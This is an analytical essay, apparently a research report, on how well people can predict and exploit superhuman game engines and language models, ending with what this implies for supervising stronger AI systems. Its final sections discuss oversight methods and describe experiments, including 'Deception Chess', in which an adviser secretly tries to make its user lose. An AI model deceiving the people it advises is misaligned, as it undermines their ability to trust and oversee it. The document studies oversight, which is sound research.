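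The professionals planned to find holes in Libratus's strategy and shared what they had learned every night, but Libratus also changed every night. IBTimes UK's *Humanity folds* quotes Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's creators, as saying that a program analysed which holes the professionals had found and exploited, then repaired the top three. Chou said looking for weaknesses had been "taxing", according to GeekWire. The professionals lost by more than 1.7 million virtual dollars, and Communications of the ACM puts the margin at 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands.

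Sandholm's account suggests that motivated experts can find weaknesses in a stronger program within days. It doesn't show how many chips the professionals could have won by exploiting those weaknesses, and the number may have been small. They might have lost even if Libratus had never changed. To find out, the organisers would have needed to run part of the match without the nightly repairs.

The adversary that beat KataGo trained under the opposite conditions. It needed no prize money, it could play over a million games, and each version of KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary trained. Even so, much of what it learned worked only against particular versions. After Wang and colleagues retrained it against the repaired KataGo, its win rate against the original network fell from 97% to 56%.

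## Handicap matches against engines, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI Five won more than 99% of its public games, so a team could have learned to understand it much better and still lost every time. Games without a handicap against any superhuman engine have the same problem. By the usual rating formula, a chess player rated 800 points below an engine should score about 1% of the points, or 0.3 points over 30 games. Learning enough about the engine to gain 100 rating points would raise the expected score to 0.5 points, too small a difference to notice. With a handicap that makes the sides even, the same gain would raise the expected score from 15 points to about 19.

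The drawback of a head start is that players can use it without knowing anything about the engine. A chess player who is a rook ahead can exchange pieces against any opponent until the extra rook decides the game.

### Engines trained to beat people

An ordinary chess engine plays rather badly when it starts a knight down. If every move loses to the best reply, the engine's search does little to identify the moves a person would find hard to answer.

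A group of volunteers has adapted Leela Chess Zero to deal with this. Their programs, each of which starts without a particular piece, had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. The first version, in early 2024, used a regular Leela network with "contempt", a setting that makes the engine choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the next step, in which the developers had the program play knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human players, then trained the network further on those games. The network could then learn which positions people tend to misplay, or at least which ones a good imitation of them misplays.

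The program does this with very little search. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the program's limit as 20,000 positions per move, a tiny fraction of what Stockfish can examine in a second. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman chooses the program's openings, partly by how well they have worked against people.

Both sources report results at knight odds:

| Program | Human opponent | Human wins | Draws | Program wins | Human's score |
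|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine | Grandmasters in three matches | 10 | 8 | 3 | 67% |
| Leela, regular network, March 2024 | David Navara | 6 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| Leela, odds network, by November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 2 | 2 | 14 | 17% |
| Leela, odds network, December 2024 | Awonder Liang | 1 | 7 | 6 | 32% |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and both played mostly at three minutes each plus two seconds a move. The difference between their scores corresponds to about 280 rating points, but with only 10 and 14 games, much of it could be chance. Lenderman had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move and still did worse than either.

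The new network probably made the difference. If so, a program can learn a good deal about human mistakes by practising against a simulated human. The grandmasters had nothing equivalent to train on. Any habits Navara noticed in March also might not have held for the program Liang played in December.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the Leela programs, mostly at rook odds, meaning that the program started without a rook. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws. The program replied at blitz speed while playing up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the program won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. Chess players had long assumed that a master with an extra rook would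 beat any engine in a slow game.

The human players in those games had an average rating of 2166, and the program performed like a player rated 2321. Against the nine players with master titles, it performed at 2417. The organisers explain the difference by saying that the program repeats moves for a draw after a bad opening, which weaker players accept and stronger players refuse. That does not fit the results well, because the titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others only 3 of 14. A likelier reason is that many of the untitled players were better than their ratings. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and ratings lag when young players improve quickly.

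The winners simplified into endgames the program could not save. Most losers overlooked something in a complicated position, often one that a master would usually work out with enough time. Every winner had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. The organisers conclude that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. That probably overstates the difficulty, because Lichess calculates accuracy from drops in win probability, and a player who starts as an overwhelming favourite and wins usually has few large drops.

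Thinking time had a large effect. Grandmasters from the world's top 50 had scored 14½ out of 59 at rook odds since February 2025, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds a move. The players in Jerusalem were rated about 550 points lower but scored slightly better because they had more time. The organisers estimate that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans, compared with about 500 in chess without odds. So people seem to score against the program mainly by calculating during the game. A player who could predict it well would presumably need less time.

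At slow speeds, the organisers now consider rook odds an even match for a player rated about 2400, and knight odds an even match for one rated about 2600. These estimates came from playing the games, and general knowledge of how strong engines are had not been enough.

### Practice at queen for knight

A public challenge in early 2026 provides better evidence about the effect of practice, because players could return to the program over several days. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes a version of the program that starts without its queen while the human starts without a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours.

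Players first had three minutes each with no added time, and the program scored over 86% against the strongest of them. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters (the title below grandmaster), grandmasters and one player of similar strength played more than 400 games at the new speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, had a winning score. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished 20–14. He said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds program had helped him.

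Xiong's recovery after the first day is weak evidence of learning. He played only 34 games at this speed, and the prize required a winning score across 30 consecutive games, so he probably played few games on the first day. A player with a 59% chance of winning each game would lose more games than they won on about one day in five, whether they played four games that day or ten.

His rating might also explain his overall score. The program's results corresponded to an international blitz rating of about 2582, against which a player rated 2700 should score about 66%. Xiong scored 59%. However, Leela Chess Zero reports that other players with ratings above the program's scored below 50%, so ratings seem to have overestimated how well people would do. Xiong's experience is one plausible reason he did better.

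The result of the runner-up, Felix Xie, is harder to explain by general strength. Xie is only an international master, but he scored 25–32, while the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell did not come close to an even score. Xie may have learned how to play this program during his 57 games, or he may just be unusually good at fast chess.

If Xiong's earlier games helped, he had learned something that carried over to a different handicap and a slower speed. The queen-for-knight program also used a network its developers had made for rook odds, so he probably couldn't have relied on memorised replies. But what he might have learned does not amount to a general model of the program. Kaufman notes that the program often tries to block the position, so that the human can make progress only by giving back material. The program also usually allows a draw by repetition when it is far behind,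 and beating it takes more than 70 moves on average. A player who knows this can keep the position open, save time for a long endgame and stay calm, without being able to predict the program's next move.

The program's performance was over 100 rating points lower after Kaufman added the extra second, but the drop may reflect practice as well as the extra time, because most of the slower games came after people had already practised at the faster speed. Lichess keeps dated records of these games, so researchers could separate the two effects by following each player's score against one version of the program at one speed. They would need to track the versions because the developers often change the networks and the search.

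Even a steadily rising score would not show what the player had learned. Someone who had learned only how to convert an extra queen into a win would score better without getting better at predicting the program's next move.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Go players can give a head start without removing anything from the game. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the engine he had studied with for years. He had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of komi. The head start was worth about 18 points of territory.

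Shin had asked for these terms. He told the Korean newspaper 부산일보 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that level games were still out of reach and that a human playing at full strength could barely hold out. Even playing with a two-stone handicap had felt like facing a wall at first, but he grew more confident as he prepared.

Many others in the Go world expected less and thought that a single win would be an achievement, according to 김 (2026) in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, explains the pessimism by pointing to the Chinese engine FineArt, which wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, with a minute a move for each side. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time.

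凤凰网 (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%. That figure presumably came from KataGo or a similar program, which estimates what would happen if both players were about as strong as the engine, so it was a poor forecast of a game between a human and KataGo. A professional who studies with an engine sees such win probabilities every day, but has to learn separately how well they predict the result when a human plays the position out.

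The result of the first game comes from 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*; the second from 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*; and the third from 김.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result | How much of the head start KataGo recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | All of it |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points | About 14 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points | About 7 points |

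### A misleading third move

KataGo's second stone in the first game, the third move by Morse's count, was a strange approach to a corner from three spaces away, on the fourth line from the edge. Morse took this as a sign that the organisers had switched on handicap mode, a setting for games in which KataGo gives its opponent a head start. KataGo trains for such games with unequal amounts of search on the two sides. The side with more search learns to play aggressive moves that an opponent with less search will probably answer badly.

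Shin seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Morse recalls from an interview that Shin thought KataGo would choose moves to exploit him instead of the best moves, and became too defensive. Shin later felt he had to make up for this, so he invaded the centre and started a fight that he lost. 천 (2026) also reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* that an unexpected early move preceded the defeat.

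But handicap mode was apparently off. Morse says the organisers had toned down some of KataGo's handicap features, and the sponsors talked about strengthening the engine's settings for a future match. KataGo's search has a small random element, so it could have picked the move with its normal settings, though Morse considers that astonishingly unlikely. If the mode was off, two people who knew KataGo well misread the same move in the same way, much as Kasparov had read too much into one of Deep Blue's moves.

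Shin's remarks in the blog Live in the Future, which credits some of them to a Korean newspaper, suggest another explanation. He said he had "simply copied AI moves", which led to heavy fighting and frequent losses. He lost only one game in the match, so he was probably also describing practice games. If the quotation is accurate, knowing which move KataGo would choose in his place had not helped him much against it. An engine's first choice may be best only for a player who can handle the resulting fight as well as the engine can. A high match rate, such as Shin's 37.5%, therefore does not necessarily help against the engine.

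### Shrinking the board

Shin opened the second game with the flying dagger, a complicated joseki that once gave engines trouble. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he wanted to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up, not to exploit that weakness.

According to Morse, Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo. The sequence would be extremely hard to work out at the board, and KataGo has no information about what its opponent remembers. Shin could probably predict most of its replies in that corner, but he did so by recalling moves he had already studied. His local heuristic was reliable because he used it in exactly the kind of position it came from, and his skill lay in choosing to play there.

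The moves Shin had memorised covered only part of the game. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin said that at one point he thought he would lose, but then he calmed down and found the right move. He won after about 4 hours and 50 minutes. Viewers who ran KataGo for longer at home found different moves for it in the late fighting, and Morse thinks KataGo might have won in handicap mode.

According to 羊城晚报, when an engine attacks or leaves a weak group undefended in such fights, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer. This belief is usually right, so professionals avoid fighting, but it also makes an engine's mistakes hard to punish. Kasparov may have had this problem when he resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue. Shin fought back in this game, so he was evidently able to set the belief aside when he had to.

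### Spending the head start

KataGo chose a different first move in the third game, so Shin could not repeat the second game. Both players began by securing territory. Shin then built a large area along the top and into the centre, and stayed ahead to the end.

Morse explains that Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of territory to settle positions that might otherwise have become complicated. He had to limit these concessions because he would also lose points by accident. KataGo recovered about 7 points over Shin's 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move, compared with 0.10 in the second game. Morse couldn't find any single move that he would call a mistake.

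Loss per move would count the deliberate concessions as errors. Suppose one move keeps a 12-point lead but leaves three groups unsettled, while another settles all three and reduces the lead to 11. An engine that assumes perfect play by both sides will score the second move as a one-point loss, but a human facing KataGo may win more often with it. To choose well, Shin had to predict how much KataGo would gain from the unsettled groups, which is more useful than knowing its next move.

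Shin told 부산일보 that before move 100 he was sure he would win, because he did not expect the territories to change much. He was probably talking about this game. If so, he correctly forecast the result of a game against a superhuman engine while more than half of it remained. However, he recalled the forecast afterwards, whereas Fan Hui wrote his down during the game. Shin had also misjudged his prospects earlier in the week. He began the match aiming for three wins, and after the first defeat he thought even one would be hard.

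Before the match, he had announced a general plan to avoid complicated fights and win by territory. During the three games, he seems to have learned to keep to that plan against his instincts when KataGo did something strange. He said afterwards that giving up his usual style to play defensively had been difficult.

### How much the conditions helped

Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while he was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. This was enough for superhuman play, but more time or better hardware might have changed some of its moves.

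The time limits also make the comparison with FineArt's record less surprising, because professionals have only a minute a move in those games. In chess, people playing the Leela programs performed hundreds of rating points better in slow games, and a Go professional probably benefits from extra time too. Shin is also much stronger than the average professional and had a large prize to prepare for. These advantages could explain much of his result even if he has no special ability to predict KataGo.

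The final margin is also weak evidence of how Shin would do in a level game. He won by 11.5 points with a head start of about 18, which might suggest that he could nearly match KataGo without one, but even Morse, who did this calculation, doubts that conclusion. KataGo had to take risks to catch up or else accept a narrower defeat, while Shin could give away points from a lead that he would not start with in a level game.

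### Whether Shin had a general model of KataGo

Some of Shin's knowledge seems to go beyond particular positions. 김 reports that Shin said after the match that KataGo's perfectionism could be a weakness, because it did not gamble even when behind. This fits the way an engine searches, since the search assigns no value to a trap that works only against a bad answer. Shin could use this rule in a position he had never seen, and the third game suggests he did.

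But the rule depends on KataGo's settings. The Leela odds programs trained on games against an imitation of people, and they keep positions complicated when they are behind. KataGo's handicap mode would push it toward the same style. Shin expected a similar style in the first game, when the mode was apparently off, which hurt him. So he understood that KataGo could play in two ways but could not tell from its moves which one he was facing. A supervisor who knows a system well in one configuration could have the same difficulty if someone changes the configuration without telling them.

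Shin's knowledge of KataGo's evaluations is more limited. Morse believes that Shin calculated sequences at least as well as KataGo during the match but judged the resulting positions less accurately. Shin might read out two lines that both leave him ahead by seven to nine points and be unable to tell which is better. This is only one teacher's opinion, and it contradicts the common view that machines are better at calculation and people at judgment, but it agrees with Kit Woolsey's view of TD-Gammon.

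In commentaries on his championship games, Shin has also sometimes rejected KataGo's recommended move as an error and given another, according to Morse. A much longer search could test many of these claims. If he proved usually right, that would be better evidence that he has a predictive model of the engine than winning with two stones.

The sponsors plan to hold the match every year. Morse has heard that in 2027 KataGo may be allowed to compute during its opponent's turns and use handicap mode, with the handicap still at two stones. A worse result for Shin would not show that his knowledge was out of date, since the engine would also be stronger. The organisers could learn more by telling him the settings beforehand and recording his predictions during each game.

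## Whether regular users can predict language models, 2023 to 2026

Shin Jinseo had studied KataGo for years but still seems to have misjudged its settings in his first game against it. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT have had less time to learn, and the programs they use are less stable. Chatbots run on language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Researchers have tested whether people can tell which questions a model will get right, recognise text it has written, and predict its answers to new questions.

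### How language models differ from game engines

A player can install one version of an engine and practise against it indefinitely, but companies often replace language models, and users of an online chatbot may have no say in when. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, including ten that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2023.

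Some of what a user learns about one model may still apply to the next. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different companies were nearly always right, but tended to give the same wrong answers on the hardest questions. Many of the errors involved updating a probability given new evidence. A user who has learned to check one model's work on such questions has good reason to check the others' too.

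A language model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded, whereas a chess position is the same however a player describes it. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" while succeeding at "3913 + 92 =". They tried 15 natural phrasings of every question and found that later models were less sensitive to phrasing, though some variation remained on both easy and hard questions.

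A language model can give different results even when the prompt is identical. *Beyond accuracy* reports on twelve models, each run three times on a medical education task. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. A game engine can also choose different moves in the same position, but the moves are usually of similar value.

An engine also scores every position on one scale, which makes it possible to calculate loss per move. No comparable scale exists for an email or a piece of advice. A user can ask a language model how confident it is, but the answer is a poor substitute. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing their likely successes from their likely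 failures, although Claude models did improve. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares each model's confidence with the average confidence of 20 models. In all but one case, the average better predicted whether the model would be right, and in the remaining case the two were about equal.

Language models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Someone who knows only that a game engine is superhuman can assume that its move is probably better than their own. That assumption is much less safe with a language model, and people seem slow to give it up. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary.

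### Which questions a model will get right

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is based on 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

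Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to estimate what people would expect after seeing any given answer, then compared these estimates with the answers of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best. On average, people would have given a probability of 57% to what GPT-4 went on to do (answer correctly or not), compared with 50% for someone who said 50% every time.

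GPT-4 scored lowest of the eight models, at 0.379, when the score put much more weight on wrong answers, as it should for someone who will use a model only if they are 99% sure of it. The gap was tiny and could be due to chance, since the best-scoring model, the much weaker Alpaca, got 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence, which is plausible because people who see a model get the first question right expect more of it on the second. With this weighting, the score is almost equal to the average probability of failure that people gave to questions the model got wrong. So for each of the eight models, people would have given the questions it failed an average chance of success of a little over 60%. The survey never named a model, so participants could not use any experience with a particular one.

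Zhou and colleagues examined whether people can predict a language model's errors from the difficulty of a question. They used five kinds of task, such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and had people rate how hard the questions would be for an average person. Models made more errors on the questions people expected to be hard, so a user who predicted errors from difficulty would do better than chance. But users could not count on the models to be right at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and on some tasks it still failed questions that almost anyone would call easy.

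In a second experiment, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check quickly. On other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason: fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from evaluators.

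Users can also be misled by how hard a task is for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used maths problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people find them. Participants still relied heavily on difficulty to predict its performance, and the mistake persisted after they had seen many of its results. Two earlier experiments described in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that participants thought a model less accurate if it had failed an "easy" task than if it had failed a hard one. This would be a sensible inference about a person, since people who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones.

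Users might judge how well a model will do on a question by how hard people find it. This rule works for many kinds of question but fails for others, and nothing in the question shows which kind it is. A chess player who distrusts an engine's score in a fortress has a better rule, because the player knows what causes the error.

These experiments tested models from 2023 or earlier, but the heuristic still works for newer ones. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether newer models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Specialists rated how difficult each result was to predict and how feasible it was to predict without running the experiment. The models were more accurate on the questions the specialists rated easier and more feasible, but the models' own confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The specialists were rating the questions rather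 than the models, so their ratings could be useful even if they knew nothing about language models.

### Recognising machine-written text

Experience makes a large difference when people only have to recognise a model's writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read non-fiction articles and say whether a person or a model wrote each one. Every article by a person had a machine-written counterpart with the same title and a similar length.

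On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. Five people who often used models for writing identified 93% and wrongly flagged 3%. The two groups were similarly confident, at 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. The frequent users received no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles they eventually read.

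The sample was only five people, and experience may not be the only reason they did well. Russell and colleagues first found one person who was nearly perfect and who edited machine-written text every day, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. People who edit for a living may be unusually attentive readers.

The later rounds tested whether their knowledge carried over to other models and to disguised text. The table shows the share of the 30 machine-written articles in each round that they identified.

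| Machine-written articles | Average of the five | Lowest individual | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to write more like a human | 74% | 0% | 100% |

Two of the five readers did poorly on some models, which the majority vote conceals. One had never used Claude and relied especially on words that ChatGPT overuses. This reader missed six of Claude's 30 articles and wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human ones. Another had treated informal writing as a sign of a human author. That reader identified at least 26 of the 30 AI-generated articles in each of the first three rounds, but only five by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and none after Russell and colleagues had prompted it to sound more human. Both readers had learned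 rules of thumb that failed when the model changed. The other three continued to do well, probably because they used several kinds of evidence, including an article's originality and whether it ended on a vaguely optimistic note.

Recognising a style is easier than predicting a decision because a reader can combine many clues from one text. If each clue, such as a favourite word, points to the right author 60% of the time and the clues are independent, a reader who goes with the majority will be right about 85% of the time with 25 clues and 98% of the time with 101. Real clues overlap, so the improvement is smaller, but an article of several hundred words contains plenty of them. Someone who predicts a single yes-or-no answer with 60% accuracy cannot improve the odds this way. Like a reader recognising a style, Regan's method for detecting cheats at chess combines evidence from many moves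 without having to predict the next one.

The reader also has the finished text to examine. A frequent user could recognise a model's medical advice as machine-written from phrases it repeats whatever the subject. The same user might have no idea what the model would recommend to the next patient, because that depends on the details of the case.

### Predicting an answer in a new situation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of each question. They told the volunteers to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it.

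The volunteers predicted the model correctly 61.4% of the time without the explanations and 63.4% of the time with them, and guessing would give 50%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point gain could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The explanations mainly increased these volunteers' confidence, although Hong and Roth say that explanations help users predict a model.

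Accuracy depended heavily on how the question had changed. When the only change was a word, such as "all" becoming "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time before seeing an explanation. When the new question reversed something the original took for granted, they were right only 36% of the time, and 40% with an explanation. Many wrote that they had assumed the model would repeat its answer, which works for small changes but does worse than a coin toss for large ones. Explanations helped when they included a rule that also covered the new question, but some volunteers changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

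Newer models' explanations have not clearly made the models easier to predict, at least when other AI models make the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well five models of varying strength, up to Claude Opus 4.8, could predict two Qwen models' responses to altered prompts. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour better. The new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and they helped the weaker predictors while making the stronger ones less accurate.

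*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people predict an AI chatbot's choices when there is no right answer. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine economic decisions, such as how much to bet or give away. They then predicted what the chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf in the same situations and one new one. They could read its instructions and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of its average choice.

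| Problem | People's own average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

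In all nine problems that people had also faced themselves, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o chose. In eight of them, the prediction was between the two, but only 8 to 20% of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's choice. In the first bet in the table, the prediction was further from GPT-4o's choice than the human average was. Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. When someone gave away ten more of their 100 tokens than average, their prediction of how many GPT-4o would give was typically about three and a half tokens higher.

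GPT-4o bet much less than people on the first gamble, which returns 1.05 tokens on average per token bet, and more than people on the second, which returns 1.25. To predict both bets correctly, a participant would have needed to understand that the model responded more strongly to the odds than people did. No simple correction, such as expecting the model to be more cautious than people, would have fixed the predictions.

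In September 2025, He and colleagues had another 300 people predict what other participants would choose. These predictions were far more accurate than those about the chatbot, so the task itself was not impossibly hard. They predicted a gift of 24 out of 100 tokens, and the actual average was 20. People can evidently use themselves as a model of other people, and they do much the same with a chatbot, but it works badly.

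The test was somewhat unfair to regular users, though. Participants did not know which model they were predicting, and GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

### Heavy users and researchers

He and colleagues found that people who used AI tools at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o no more accurately than other people. The same was true of people who paid for a subscription. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large benefit from experience.

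This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues' result because the two groups of users had practised different things. People who edit a chatbot's writing see its style every day, but few users ask it to gamble or divide money with a stranger, and fewer still write down a prediction and check it. Professional Go players probably missed KataGo's weakness with rings of stones for a similar reason. Two days a week is also very little exposure compared with Shin Jinseo's ten hours a day.

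Technical knowledge may not help much either. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people who used ChatGPT did better on a task but overestimated how well they had done, and that technical AI literacy did not prevent this. The study tested how people judged their own results, which is only loosely related to predicting the model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that repeated use cannot completely remove misjudgements of what an AI system can do. None of these studies followed people as they got to know one model over months, so it is hard to know how far practice could reduce such misjudgements. In the title of their 2025 paper, Berger, Burton and colleagues call human learning an "understudied but promising lever" for improving joint work with AI.

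AI researchers are the closest equivalent to grandmasters, but none of these experiments compared them with novices. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studies how training a model to behave in one way changes its behaviour in other situations. It reports that researchers in the field have repeatedly been surprised, and that the field's ability to predict such changes "is lacking and relies on heuristics" drawn from earlier experiments.

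Specialists have had more success at predicting average scores. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, where the actual score of 50.3% was far above the range they thought likely. Later results fell near the middle of the range forecast by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A score of 69.6% on MATH was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was at the 66th. Forecasting a score is more like predicting the result of a game than predicting a move, because someone can expect a model to get 70% on a mathematics test without knowing which questions it will get wrong.

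## What the record implies for supervising stronger systems

A person supervising a system that outperforms them can predict what it will do, check what it has done, or judge it by its results. Someone who lets an AI system rewrite a company's software, for example, could predict its changes, read each change before accepting it, or see whether the software keeps working. Players have used all three methods with engines, and some have worked much better than others.

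### Anticipating a system from its aim

Under Vinge's principle, a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, but a supervisor may not need to. According to Arbital, Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves but still knew that it would steer the game towards positions it scored as won. On this view, a supervisor can know what outcome a system will pursue without being able to predict each step it will take.

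The game record gives this view some support. Fan Hui and Shin Jinseo both reasoned from what each engine was built to do. Fan read AlphaGo's quiet moves as a sign that it was safely ahead, and Shin expected KataGo not to gamble when behind.

The main objection to applying this record to general AI systems is that a game engine's aim is known. The rules define winning, and programmers build that definition into the training. Developers of a general AI system also choose what to reward, but they cannot be sure that the trained system pursues exactly that. As a partial answer, Arbital suggests looking for a short description of the results of a system's past actions and expecting similar results in the future.

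Several aims can be consistent with the same past behaviour. Someone who had seen only AlphaGo's close games could hardly have told whether it was maximising its chance of winning or its margin, because the two aims usually lead to the same moves when a game is close. The difference showed when AlphaGo had a comfortable lead and gave points away. A supervisor likewise learns about a system's aim only from situations where the possible aims lead to different actions, and the most important of those situations may not have come up yet.

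Even knowing a system's aim is not enough to predict its results. KataGo plays to win, but a forecast based on that aim and its general strength would have missed its losses to the ring attack.

Predicting most of a system's actions may not help much either, because a few can decide the outcome. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) tested a weak chess engine that received occasional moves from a strong one. Without help, the weak engine averaged 0.51 points per game. With the best method of choosing when to intervene, one move from the strong engine raised the average to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. So a supervisor who predicted all but two of a system's actions could still miss the ones that mattered. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a supervisor who can make only a few careful checks could gain a lot from them. But the method relies on calculating the value of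 each intervention, which a supervisor usually cannot do.

### Checking untrusted advice

Players can check an engine's move without being able to predict it. They do this constantly, but they know that the engine is designed to find good moves. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment without that assurance. A player would receive advice from a program far stronger than either the player or the opponent. The advice would be meant either to help the player or to make the player lose, and the player would know only the probability of each. Deception would be likely enough that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better still by following some of it.

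In one version, the player chooses a move before hearing the advice, then either keeps that move or switches to a suggested one, so the experimenters can see when the advice had an effect. AI programs would play every role during training, and people could later replace the advised player. Miller and colleagues would count it as bad news if the best strategy were always to ignore the adviser. If the best strategy were to follow only advice the player can understand, they would take this as a sign that comprehensible advice is the key to handling more powerful systems.

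The friendly adviser also has a hard task, because its best moves may look strange and a deceptive adviser can copy anything it says to prove its good faith. The best move may also be bad advice if the player cannot follow it up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) develops a method for choosing chess advice that accounts for how people are likely to continue, and tests it in simulations and with 20 players from local clubs. A supervisor who judged such an adviser by an engine's evaluations could mistake advice suited to the player for sabotage.

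Members of the forum LessWrong tried a version of the experiment with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex faced a weakened engine with help from three people, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The organiser estimated Alex's US rating at very roughly 800–900, the advisers' at up to 1500–1600, and the engine's at 1200–1300.

Alex won. He concentrated on whether each suggested move was good and spent little effort working out who was lying. He found judging moves much easier than finding them, and thought he was playing better than he would have alone. He was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

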